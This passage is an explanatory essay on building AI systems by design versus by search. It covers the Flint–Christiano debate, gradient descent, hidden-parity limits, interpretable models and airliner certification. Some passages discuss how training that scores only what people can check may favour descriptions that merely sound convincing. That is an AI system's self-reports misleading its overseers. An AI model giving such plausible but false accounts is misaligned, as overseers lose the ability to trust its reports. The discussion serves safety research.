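# Designing AI Systems from First Principles or Finding Them by Search: The Evidence on Both Sides

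## What "design" and "search" mean, and how the question arose

People make working machines and programs in two broad ways, by design and by search. In design, they build the thing from parts they understand, so they can give a simple and accurate account of how it works. In search, they choose a way to score candidates and let an optimisation process try or adjust them until one scores well. Bridges, air conditioners and databases come from design. Today's strongest AI systems come mainly from search. Their makers settle the general form of the system and the way to score it, and a computer then adjusts billions of numbers until the score is high. The makers can measure how well the result performs, but they mostly cannot explain how it works.

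Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, gave the two words these meanings in an August 2020 essay, *Search versus design*. Two months earlier, Flint and Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, had disagreed about how much hope to place in design as a route to powerful AI. Their exchange took place in Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* and the comments beneath it. Christiano also raised the possibility that AI systems might do the designing, which has since become testable.

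### Sorting a list of integers

In Flint's main example, which is deliberately small, someone who has never seen the textbook sorting methods needs a program that sorts any list of integers from smallest to largest. They could write it from scratch in the programming language Python, or they could train a neural network, a large adjustable formula, on unsorted lists paired with their sorted versions.

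Training a network to sort lists looks attractive because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is, so the training signal is consistent. A computer can also generate as many examples as needed, and the range of possible inputs is known. But even if the trained network passed every test, Flint would not use it where a single wrong output would kill many people.

Any set of tests has a longest list and a largest integer, so passing every test does not show what happens beyond those limits. Even within them, tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ lists of ten 32-bit integers, and a machine that checked a billion lists a second for a century would check about 3 × 10¹⁸. Confidence in the untested cases requires a reason to expect the same results on them, which the test score does not provide.

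It is easy to show why the written routine works. Suppose it takes the integers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those already sorted. A list of one integer is already in order. If the first *k* integers are in order, inserting the next one leaves *k* + 1 in order. The method therefore sorts lists of every length, and a reader can see this without running it, though tests still help catch typing errors.

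To be similarly sure about the network, Flint would in effect recover a design from it after the fact. Flint would study the operations and numbers in each layer, watch examples pass through, write fragments of pseudocode for larger and larger pieces, and finally check whether the combined pseudocode is a correct sorting method.

The example favours design. Sorting has a known direct solution, and Flint acknowledges that the whole point of machine learning is to handle problems that have none. The demand for zero errors is also stricter than most systems face, since engineers try to build systems so that a single fault doesn't kill anyone. Flint later conceded this but kept the narrower claim that a sophisticated AI system will have some properties that must hold at every step, and that testing from the outside is a poor way to establish them.

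### How an optimiser finds a network

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum to the next layer, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. These weights are most of the network's parameters, and large networks have billions of them. Programmers choose how to arrange the units but not what the weights are.

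The usual way to set them is gradient descent. It starts from random parameters, measures the error on some examples, works out for each parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, *L* for the error and η for the size of the step:

θ ← θ − η ∇*L*(θ)

A model with a single parameter *w*, which outputs *w* times its input, illustrates the procedure. In its one training example, the input is 2 and the correct output is 6, so the error can be measured as (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 1 the slope of the error is −16, which means that raising *w* reduces the error, and a step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 2.6. The next steps give 2.92 and 2.984, and *w* approaches 3. The model has learned to triple its input, a rule that nobody wrote into the program but that anyone can read from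 the value of *w*. The same procedure sets the billions of parameters in a large network, where hardly any single value means much on its own.

Gradient descent in this form needs a correct answer for each example, and often nobody has one. For example, no one can label the right move at every instant of a video game. Reinforcement learning instead uses a numerical reward, such as the game's score. It trains a policy, which maps an agent's observations to its actions. As the policy acts and receives rewards, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

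A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next fragment of text, usually with further training to follow instructions. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises programs over many steps, using error messages to guide its changes. Software companies now give these agents much of their work. In a September note on Shopify's mobile apps, Willison (2026) mentions implementation, translation, testing and review among the tasks.

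Flint's reply to Christiano describes machine learning as three steps: define a space of policies wide enough to contain a good one, set up a procedure that measures how good any policy is, and search the space for one that ranks highly. This is a peculiar way to make things. Flint imagines a chopstick factory in which one department makes sticks of every shape and size, while another grades each stick and sends back only the grade. The method is useful because it is often easier to recognise a good solution than to work one out. In 2020, for example, nobody knew how to write, from first principles, a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but a set of labelled photographs was enough to train one.

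### Construction and factorization

Flint describes design as a loop with two phases. Construction means putting available materials together to make something that works. Factorization means rearranging the result into pieces, each of which the designer can describe briefly and then stop thinking about. For example, a programmer may begin with everything in one long function. Once the basics work, the programmer notices that a stretch of code in the middle does a single job, which is to find the minimum of a given mathematical function from a given starting point. The programmer moves this code into its own function, attaches the description, and can then remember the description and forget the code, which may be long and subtle.

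Construction and factorization each go wrong without the other. A program with plenty of construction and little factorization is like a house where people have added electrical cables for years and never removed the old ones. Some software companies make the opposite mistake and lay down an elaborate structure before anyone has built anything. Engineers learn what their materials do by building, so a structure fixed in advance rests on guesses.

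Flint tested the description by writing a small tool for setting up projects on Google's cloud service. The work took about five hours over three days, and Flint stopped every ten minutes to note what the work was and how it was getting done. When the service kept returning the error code that conventionally means "forbidden", Flint spent some time on a supposed login problem, then printed the raw responses and discovered that the service returns the same code for a project that does not exist yet. Flint's working story about the material had been wrong, and a trial exposed the mistake. Flint was struck by how little the process resembled optimisation; most of it felt like following known recipes. This evidence is thin because it comes from one programmer doing a routine task with few hard algorithms, and Flint allows that a good deal of optimisation may have happened unconsciously.

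Flint describes search as construction alone. The optimiser builds a candidate, evaluates it, adjusts it and repeats. It never rearranges the candidate so that somebody can describe the pieces, because trial and error works equally well on a tangled one. Flint also argues that the vast majority of Python programs that a computer would accept are spaghetti, and the same is presumably true of the networks that a given arrangement of units can express. A process that does not select for clarity will therefore almost never produce it, and even one that started from a clear network would probably make it less clear with each step.

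The argument from numbers would be decisive if search drew candidates at random, but gradient descent does not. Flint also grants that natural selection, which is a search process, tends somewhat to produce separable subsystems, presumably because a genome can hold only so much information. So search can produce systems with parts, but there is no comparable reason for it to produce an explanation of what the parts do, which biologists have had to work out themselves.

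### The car and the tree

*Search versus design* defines a *helpful story* about an artifact as one that is both simple and accurate. A story is simple if people can easily understand it, which is different from being short. People readily grasp a set of linked database tables, but most beginners can't grasp a ring in abstract algebra, even though its definition takes only a few lines. A story is accurate if someone can treat the artifact as though it were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised.

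An *abstraction layer* is an artifact together with a description that lets people use it without knowing how it was made or how it works inside. A builder can use framing timber knowing that it is strong, won't bend and can be sawn to any length, without knowing anything about the sawmill. Similarly, a database user can think in rows and tables and ignore where the bits sit in memory.

A *comprehensible artifact* is an abstraction layer whose parts are also comprehensible artifacts, joined into the whole by a limited amount of construction, which Flint calls glue. The definition is deliberately recursive because it must apply at every level. Some glue always remains, because at the bottom there must be raw machinery that does something. Because the glue is limited, a person checking the artifact never has to understand more than a fixed amount at a time.

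A car qualifies because its driver can rely on a simple explanation of the pedals and steering wheel, the owner's manual explains the engine, and engineers can explain the engine's parts. Cars have this structure partly because many people had to share the work of designing them. A tree does not qualify, since botanists have made much progress over centuries of study but have not finished working out how trees function.

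The cat-and-dog network falls in between, and it shows why Flint needs two definitions. It is a good abstraction layer, since other programs can give it a picture and get back a label with a probability, but it is not a comprehensible artifact, because nobody knows how to divide it into distinct parts and explain what each one does. Flint ties trust to comprehensibility. Tests may be enough for simple things, but for complicated ones people also want to know how the thing works. Aviation regulators, for example, require a description of each subsystem in addition to test results.

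Christiano drew the line differently, by asking why an artifact works. A designed artifact works because of its story, the explanation its makers followed in arranging the parts, whereas one found by search works because it was selected for scoring well on an evaluation. Christiano admitted that the line is blurred, since designers also test and revise what they make. But the question is useful when an optimiser searches for a network and a description of it together, and people reward pairs in which the description sounds right. The description would still play no part in why the network works, and it might be false. Flint agreed that plain search over such pairs would fail, because it would have no way to distinguish a faithful description from a plausible one, and concluded that the artifact and its story would have to be developed together, piece by piece.

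### The exchange of June 2020

The debate began with a side remark in Christiano's "Inaccessible Information" about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was looking for a theory of intelligent agency from which people could build AI deliberately. Christiano summed up MIRI's approach as "despair + hope you can find some other way to produce powerful AI", and Flint objected to this description. Christiano's main argument was that training can directly reward only what people can check, while much of what they care about cannot be checked. Flint took this to be a fairly general case against building AI by search. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarised Flint's reply in those terms the same month, saying that to avoid the problem, people need to understand how a system works, and that looking at its inputs and outputs is not enough.

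To Flint, this sounded as though search were the only known method of engineering. Design produced nearly everything people use every day, from toothbrushes and ballpoint pens to railways and aeroplanes. Engineers may have used search for some components, but they did not use it end-to-end, to produce the whole thing from input to output with no hand-built stages between. On this view, search is a newer method that is powerful for some purposes but far from the only option.

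Christiano agreed that design had succeeded in other fields and considered this a good sign, but denied that the record carried over. Within AI, search was beating design badly, and there was no history of competitive designs to imitate or extrapolate from. Christiano also doubted that "design" named a method at all, since it seemed to mean little more than finding some way to do the job. This objection is serious because a laboratory told to design an intelligent system, unlike one told to train a larger network, has not been told what to do next.

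Christiano was hopeful about design in the longer run because the designers might be AI systems. Search improves as computing power grows, but human designers don't think any faster. If computers could do the designing, design would also improve with computing power, and the gap might close. Christiano thought the missing piece might be how to build such automated designers, and said it was completely unclear whether the result would beat search. In the meantime, Christiano planned to keep preparing for the worst from search, and to fall back on design if that work came to look hopeless enough.

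Another commenter summarized the history of AI by saying that very clever people spent a long time trying to engineer sophisticated systems without search, and it did not go very well until they started using search on a very large scale. The commenter also thought the comparison with other engineering was limited, since brains are far more complex than anything people have engineered. Flint said the commenter's history was "not such a terrible" summary of the past 20 years, but offered the self-driving cars of the day as an exception, because their algorithms owed much to design and used search only in perception and parts of planning.

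Flint and Christiano disagreed less than the opening remark suggests. Neither thought design was competitive in AI in 2020, and neither had shown whether search could be made safe. They differed over where to put effort while those questions remained open. Flint's August essay then turned a possibility Christiano had raised into a research proposal, which was to automate design until it scales with computing power as search does. This might be done either by changing machine learning so that it produces stories along with artifacts, or by watching engineers at work and automating some of what they do. Flint acknowledged that this might turn out to be equivalent to the whole problem of AI. The hope was that it would be easier, because an automated designer would only have to match what search can already produce.

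### Systems that mix the two

In a comment under Flint's reply, Vaniver pointed out that the terms are hard to apply because design and search can occupy different levels of one system, and gave two DeepMind game-playing programs as examples. AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, has a neural network that rates positions and suggests moves, and around it a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. People wrote that procedure and gave the program the rules of each game. MuZero has a similar look-ahead procedure but plans without the rules, using a model of the game that it learned from experience. Vaniver judged that Go programs that use search somewhere far outperform those that use none, but that moving search up one more level, as MuZero does, brings only a modest gain. If that holds in general, people could keep designing the upper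 levels of a system and lose little performance.

The word "search" can be confusing here, because Monte Carlo tree search is a *designed* part of AlphaZero. It looks through moves during play, whereas search in Flint's sense looks through possible programs or networks before anyone uses one. A commenter found it awkward that removing tree search from AlphaZero would leave a system that is "only search".

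The same commenter argued that if AlphaZero counts as a mixture, then so should OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, because people designed its learning algorithm. By that standard nearly every AI system is a mixture, and the label no longer distinguishes one system from another. One respondent accepted this, saying that as far as anyone knows, only biological evolution is search at every level. The respondent added that design also contains search, since engineers try out alternatives in their heads, and that even a standard ingredient of neural networks, such as the rule that replaces negative sums with zero, came out of years of trial by the research community. On this view, design is still distinctive because it comes with an explanation of why the thing will work, while a search only finds the thing.

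Another commenter asked what happens when a fully understood AI system reads a book, since learning from it would change the system and make it partly opaque again. Flint distinguished two levels. At the outer level, people or an optimiser produce the basic architecture, and Flint wanted design to play at least some part in this. At the inner level, the finished system will very likely itself use search to explain what it observes and to make plans. The commenter replied that safety problems remain very hard even when people have written the learning algorithm by hand and can read every line of it.

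Very few systems are entirely designed or entirely found by search. Describing which part of each system people designed and which part an optimiser found therefore tells a reader more than sorting whole systems into two groups.

| System | Designed | Found by search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written sorting routine | The whole routine | Nothing |
| Sorting network | Arrangement of units, training procedure | The parameters, and with them the method of sorting |
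| AlphaZero | Rules of the game, tree search, training procedure | The network that rates positions and suggests moves |
| MuZero | Tree search, training procedure | The same kind of network, plus the model of how the game unfolds |
| OpenAI Five | Training procedure, arrangement of units | The policy that plays |

A coding agent may write a decision program, which is a policy in the form of readable code that runs without calling a language model. Search produced the agent's own parameters, which nobody can read, but the program is a separate artifact and could still count as designed. That depends on whether a simple and accurate account of the program exists, and on whether the agent used that account to build it or just kept changing lines until the score went up.

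## Arguments from theory: what search can find and what people can write

The main theoretical argument for search is that people can often recognise a good result without knowing how to produce one. Ajeya Cotra illustrates this with tic-tac-toe in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*. A programmer has to understand in detail how to play well to write a program that does so. Searching for one requires only a template that takes the moves so far and returns a legal next move, and a way to compare candidates, such as playing them against each other. The program that wins may play better than the programmer does.

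### Checking an answer and finding one

Computer scientists study a stricter version of this gap. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute or two, but completing it may take an hour. The theorist Lance Fortnow informally describes the P versus NP problem as the question of whether computers can efficiently compute everything they can efficiently verify (*Respect the P v NP Problem*, Computational Complexity, 2026). "Efficiently" here means in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most theorists expect the answer to be no.

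Many of them also relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of small logical conditions can all hold at once. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's new method for 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

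Answers that are easier to check than to find do not by themselves favour search, because they are hard for an optimiser to find too. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) count the candidates that a blind search would have to test. An alphabet of 128 characters gives about 1.2 × 10²¹ strings of ten characters, which is shorter than most single lines of code. A computer that tested a billion strings a second would need about 37,000 years to try them all.

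Gradient descent is practical because it does not try candidates one by one. Cotra compares each step to trying every possible direction at once. The argument for search therefore depends on the gradient pointing in a useful direction.

When search works, an optimiser can turn computing power into better results. Flint and Christiano both stressed this in 2020, and Richard Sutton drew the same conclusion from the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Engineers also use computers to simulate and test their designs, and they build on parts that other people have finished. But somebody still has to understand each new part, and faster hardware does little to speed that up. More computing power doesn't always make search succeed, either. Cotra concedes that a network capable of some task might exist and yet be astronomically unlikely to be found by gradient descent.

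### How much people would have to write

Even when people know how to do something, their knowledge may be far too large to write down. Researchers have measured how much a network can store, which gives a rough idea of how much knowledge is involved.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, universities, employers and other details. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits it takes to record them. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities, for example, takes about 16 bits. They then used each trained model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it must have stored. After enough training, models of many sizes and shapes stored about two bits per parameter.

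At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters can hold 2 × 10¹² bits, or 250 gigabytes. A program of a million lines, at roughly 40 bytes a line, takes up 40 megabytes, or 3.2 × 10⁸ bits, so the model can hold about 6,000 times as much. To fill 250 gigabytes, people would have to write more than six billion lines, which would take about 625,000 programmer-years at 10,000 lines per programmer per year. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, measured with random data, which has no general pattern for a model to learn. That figure would raise the ratio to about 11,000.

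Real models probably store less than these figures allow. Allen-Zhu and Li reached two bits only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At 100 appearances, the figure fell to one bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. People can also write far more than the million-line program. *Search versus design* mentions search engines with billions of lines of code, built in a few years. So a large enough organisation can write a program close in size to what the network can store, though code is repetitive and contains less information than its length suggests.

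A better reply is that a program can look things up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a free public database. A short program can get these facts by querying Wikidata directly, and it will return exactly what is stored there, including any correction made that morning.

But the reply works best for the kind of knowledge Allen-Zhu and Li measured, which consists of a name, an attribute and a value. No one has a table of what makes a photograph look like a cat or a sentence sound natural. The program also has to understand a question, however the user words it, before it can fetch the right row. The two-bit figure doesn't measure how much space such skills take up. The main obstacle to writing them down may be that people don't know what to write, rather than that there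 is too much to write.

### A rule that gradient descent cannot find

Suppose a panel has 30 switches and a lamp. Somebody has secretly picked some of the switches, and the lamp lights when an odd number of those are on. The task, called learning a hidden parity, is to predict whether the lamp will light for new settings, given examples of random settings and whether the lamp was lit. There are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible subsets of switches.

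Linear algebra solves it easily. Let *v*₁ be 1 if the first switch belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not, and so on for the others. Each example then gives one equation, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three switches, suppose that turning on switches 1 and 2 lights the lamp, that switch 2 alone leaves it dark, and that switches 2 and 3 light it:

*v*₁ + *v*₂ = 1  *v*₂ = 0  *v*₂ + *v*₃ = 1

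So the subset contains switches 1 and 3. With 30 switches, the same procedure needs at least 30 examples. A wrong subset fits a random example half the time, so after 40 examples the chance that any of the billion wrong subsets still fits is below one in a thousand. A laptop does the arithmetic in well under a second.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, gave the same problem to a neural network. The network was large enough to represent every one of these rules, so a correct setting of its parameters existed. As they added input bits, the trained network became less accurate, and at around 30 bits its accuracy did not rise above chance in any reasonable time.

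Their explanation starts from what the gradient contains. Write *h*(*x*) for the correct answer, as +1 or −1, and *p*(*x*) for the network's output. For the squared error ½(*p* − *h*)², the gradient is the average over all inputs of

(*p*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)) ∇*p*(*x*)

The hidden subset affects only the part containing *h*(*x*) ∇*p*(*x*). Training can therefore learn about the subset only from how strongly the rule correlates with ∇*p*, which describes how the output responds to each parameter. Now, any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated and behave like perpendicular directions in space. An arrow cannot point strongly along a billion perpendicular directions at once, because the squares of its components add up to no more than the square of its length. The average squared component is therefore at most the squared length divided by the number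 of directions. For *d* bits this gives the bound

Var ≤ *G*² / 2*ᵈ*

where *G* measures the typical size of ∇*p*, and Var is the average squared amount by which the gradient changes from one hidden subset to another. With 30 bits the typical change is at most about *G*/32,768. Someone who estimates the gradient from *m* examples makes a random error of about *G*/√*m*, so the signal stands out only when *m* reaches about a billion. By then one might as well have tried every subset. The bound applies to any architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help.

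This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two methods. Linear algebra works here because every label is correct and somebody already knows that the rule is a parity. A single wrong label can produce a contradiction or the wrong subset. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that gradient descent struggles because the subset is chosen at random, and that a suitable network can learn a parity over all the bits. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can learn any parity in polynomial time if it uses small enough batches and starts from a carefully prepared network, though preparing that network is itself a form of design.

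### Tasks with and without partial credit

Parity is so hard for gradient descent because a partly correct guess does no better than chance. A guess that is right about 29 of the 30 switches predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss. By contrast, a network learning to recognise cats does better than chance even if it has picked up only pointed ears, and gradient descent can improve on that. In most tasks on which search has succeeded, partial solutions presumably help in the same way.

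*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the parity result to any family of rules in which each pair is almost independent, unless someone carefully chooses the inputs. Cryptographers design functions to look unrelated in this way.

A task with several exact steps can have the same difficulty if training scores only the final answer. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several small images at once, each containing one straight line that sloped up or down. The network had to give the parity of the slopes. Identifying the slopes and computing their parity were each easy on their own. When the researchers also supplied each image's slope during training, the network quickly learned the task for every number of images they tried. When they trained it on the final answer alone, it learned the task for one or two images but failed completely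 at three, even with eight times as many training steps.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a similar remedy for a chain of parities, a task whose worked solution computes one small parity after another. Revealing part of the solution reduces a parity over three bits to one over two, which a network can learn from far fewer examples. In both cases somebody had to know the intermediate steps. Long calculations and proofs are probably more like these tasks than recognizing cats in photographs is.

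Singhal and colleagues tested both kinds of task. They showed a language model 100 labelled examples, had it write up to five Python programs, and kept the program that made the fewest mistakes on another 100. (The "ERM" in their title stands for empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on the data.) One task was a parity over ten hidden bits out of 100, which allows about 17 trillion subsets. OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking wrote a program that got every test case right when it could run code as it worked, but did no better than chance without running code. A 75-million-parameter network trained by gradient descent on 100,000 examples fit all of them but did no better than chance on new ones. GPT-5-Thinking, which was itself trained by gradient descent, therefore found a rule that gradient descent on the examples missed.

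The advantage largely disappeared on ordinary data. Across five standard tables, including income and diabetes records, the written programs scored within two percentage points of the best conventional method and beat it on one. Every method stayed close to chance on a task built from SHA-256, a cryptographic function, although a short program can solve it. Writing programs helps a great deal when there is a short exact rule and the language model can come up with it.

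A short program that fits the data also carries a guarantee. If a program of *L* characters, from an alphabet of *A*, fits *m* random examples perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new cases of the same kind is at most

(*L* ln *A* + ln(2*L*²/δ)) / *m*

For a program of 100 characters from an alphabet of 128, 10,000 examples are enough to guarantee, with 99% confidence, an error rate of at most 5%. This guarantee is still much weaker than the proof that a sorting routine works, because it covers only cases drawn the same way as the examples and allows some mistakes. The formula gives no useful guarantee for a large network, although large networks often do well on new cases.

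### What nobody can score

In parity problems, anyone can score a guess, but the score doesn't guide the optimiser to the answer. Christiano's "inaccessible information" is a different kind of problem, in which people want to know something but cannot score guesses about it at all.

Flint explained it by imagining a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. Its astronomers record the positions of the planets over a few hundred days and train a network that predicts them well. The law of gravity is surely the most compact way to make such predictions, so the network has presumably captured it in some form, but nobody can read it off millions of weights. The astronomers therefore train the network to describe in words what moves the planets. They don't know the true law, so they can score a description only on how short it is and how plausible it sounds. The training will favour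 descriptions that people find convincing, which may have little to do with how the planets move.

Christiano makes the same distinction between what Alice will say and what she is thinking. People can check a prediction of what Alice will say by waiting to hear it, but they can't check a prediction of her thoughts that way.

The planets are one of the easier cases, because people can use a law of motion to make predictions without the network. The astronomers could give the written law to somebody who has never seen the network and score how well that person predicts the path of a new comet. A law that merely sounded right would probably fail. The argument is stronger when a description has no consequences that people can test separately, such as an AI system's report on something nobody else can observe.

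Mathematicians met a milder version of this problem in September 2026, when an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Others can check a proof step by step, so correctness is a workable target for search, but there is no comparable score for whether a proof helps people understand fluids. In Flint's terms, the account is accurate but not simple. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped originate the exponential-time hypothesis, similarly would have preferred a human to find the proof refuting it and explain the thinking behind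 it, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

Design avoids the scoring problem when people start with an explanation and build from it, but someone must already have that explanation. Astronomers who didn't know Newton's laws could not have designed a predictor around them without first discovering the laws.

### Whether an understandable model is usually available

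All this assumes that search leads to networks nobody can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that it often need not, because an understandable model that is just as accurate, or nearly so, probably exists. *Search versus design* gives the reasoning. A finite set of data cannot single out one best model. Many different models will score within a small margin of the best, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be understandable. In symbols, if *f*\* is the best model and *L* the error, the set in question contains every model *f* with

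*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε

for some small ε. Rudin and Lesia Semenova supported the argument with theorems about when such a set is likely to contain a simple model.

Far fewer models count as equally good when the data set is large. If a model is right about 70% of the time on 1,000 test cases, chance alone moves its measured accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points, so nobody can reliably separate models that differ by one point. With a million cases, chance moves it by only about 0.05 points.

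Rudin's laboratory works on models such as rule lists. One of them predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, using three conditions on age, sex and earlier offences, and a reader can follow it from top to bottom. Some algorithms find the best possible list of this kind. Flint concluded that the real trade-off is between models that are understandable and models that are easy to implement, and that researchers have to build better algorithms only once. The accuracy people give up in practice has to be measured, and the small gaps that Singhal and colleagues found on ordinary tables fit Rudin's view.

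The argument is weaker for images. Each column in a table of court records already has a meaning, such as age, but a single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would be of little use. For images, Rudin suggested a network that compares parts of a new picture with similar parts of its training pictures and shows the matches. People can inspect those matches, but the early layers that determine what counts as similar remain opaque.

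A language model that answers questions about millions of people and places also needs billions of bits of information, so no model that fits on a page will come close to the best score unless it can consult a database. An understandable language model might still exist, but it would have to be large and well organised rather than short. Flint made a related criticism of Rudin, arguing that people can understand a 3D printer with a good manual even if they can't understand it by looking. A large model with an accurate manual would satisfy Flint, but the theorems about simple models do not show that such a model exists.

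### A designed system that reads a book

A commenter on Flint's reply to Christiano pointed out that even an AI system that people designed and fully understood would become partly opaque once it learned from a book. The commenter also argued that a system that can come up with ideas its makers never had must search through possible ideas, so it will always contain some things that are new to them.

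The makers of a database do not know what rows customers will store, but they can explain how it stores and returns them, and the explanation holds for any rows. Designers could likewise build a learning system that keeps what it learns in a known place and format, so that people could look up any item. But a database only returns its contents, while an AI system acts on them. If the system reads a book about persuasion and then writes different letters, people cannot tell from an explanation of its storage format whether the letters are honest. Its designers would need to explain how it uses what it has learned, and that explanation would have to hold for books they have not read.

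So the objection limits what designers can promise, but it doesn't make the two approaches equal. The designers of a readable system at least understand how it learns from a book, even if they don't understand what it has learned. The owners of a trained network may understand neither. The commenter agreed that an opaque learning algorithm would make the safety problems even worse.

Theory alone can show that a method fails on a precisely defined class of problems, as gradient descent does on hidden parities, but not how many useful tasks belong to that class or how long people would need to design something for the rest. Fortnow's post on P versus NP gives a reason to be cautious about inferring practical limits from general theorems. Fortnow thinks AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits we would get if P equalled NP, although nobody has proved that it does.

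In the same post, from June 2026, Fortnow did not expect to live to see the question settled. By November OpenAI and Anthropic had proved the corresponding statement for algebraic calculations, and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the theorist Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would concern the hardest cases of ever larger problems, so an engineer who wanted to know whether a network or a written program would do a particular job better would still have to build both.

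## The record of design in the rest of engineering

Flint and Christiano both saw design's success in the rest of engineering as a reason for hope in AI. Airliners are a good test of that claim because they are complicated, their failures can kill people, and their makers have to explain how they work before they can enter commercial service.

### How regulators certify an airliner

Engineers begin with what the whole aircraft must do, such as stop on a runway. They list the ways it could fail to stop, such as by losing all its brakes without warning, and rate each one by its worst likely consequence. They then divide the job of stopping among the wheel brakes, the panels that reduce the wings' lift after landing, and the engines' thrust reversers, and write a requirement for each. The brake engineers divide their requirement again among pipes, valves and computers. The people who make a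 valve can then work from its requirement without knowing how the aircraft lands.

Under American rules for airliners, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any combination of failures that could cause one must be "extremely improbable". Official guidance puts this at about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can't establish such a figure by flying the aircraft, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, which would take all the world's airlines roughly 30 years.

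The manufacturer therefore has to justify the figure from the aircraft's design. Suppose either of two brake channels can stop the aircraft, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which meets the requirement. But if one failure in a thousand also disables the other channel, perhaps because the two share a pipe, the rate rises to about one in 100 million hours, and the design no longer meets the requirement. So engineers have to know how the parts connect as well as how often each one breaks.

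Tests then check the argument. A wing must survive one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. In 2006 a test wing for Airbus's A380 broke slightly below that level, so the engineers strengthened the design. For the most critical software, the manufacturer must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. A trained network would be hard to certify this way because its individual parameters don't correspond to requirements.

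The explanation can still be wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within seconds. Two crews were unable to do so, and 346 people died in crashes in 2018 and 2019. The regulator had accepted what Flint would call a simple but inaccurate story about the software.

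Even so, fatal airline accidents are rare. Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, according to *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. MD80.it's *L'analisi dell'International Civil Aviation Organization rivela le principali priorità per l'air transport* (2026) reports ICAO's count of 85 accidents on 38 million flights. Four of them were fatal, or 0.11 per million departures, down from ten fatal accidents the year before.

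Deaths nevertheless rose from 296 to 387. Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of them to the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 that lost power after taking off from Ahmedabad. Fatal accidents are so few that one crash can account for most of a year's deaths, so longer periods are more informative. TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026) reports that the airlines' trade association, which counts accidents differently, found one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

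Designers share the credit for aviation's safety with pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and crash investigators. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight in 1954, investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. Later designers could allow for fatigue because the investigators had traced the crashes to it. Some of what engineers know about aircraft came from disasters that designers did not foresee.

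### Forty-eight wooden propellers

Engineers also experiment on purpose, often because they have no adequate theory. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, examined this in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. One of its five cases concerns William Durand and Everett Lesley, who tested aircraft propellers at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) counts 125 propellers, tested under a $4,000 contract with the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor.

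Theorists of the period were confident. *The General Theory of Blade Screws*, another NACA report, promised an exact quantitative analysis of how propellers work. But *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* found that calculations needed several corrections that no generally accepted theory could supply.

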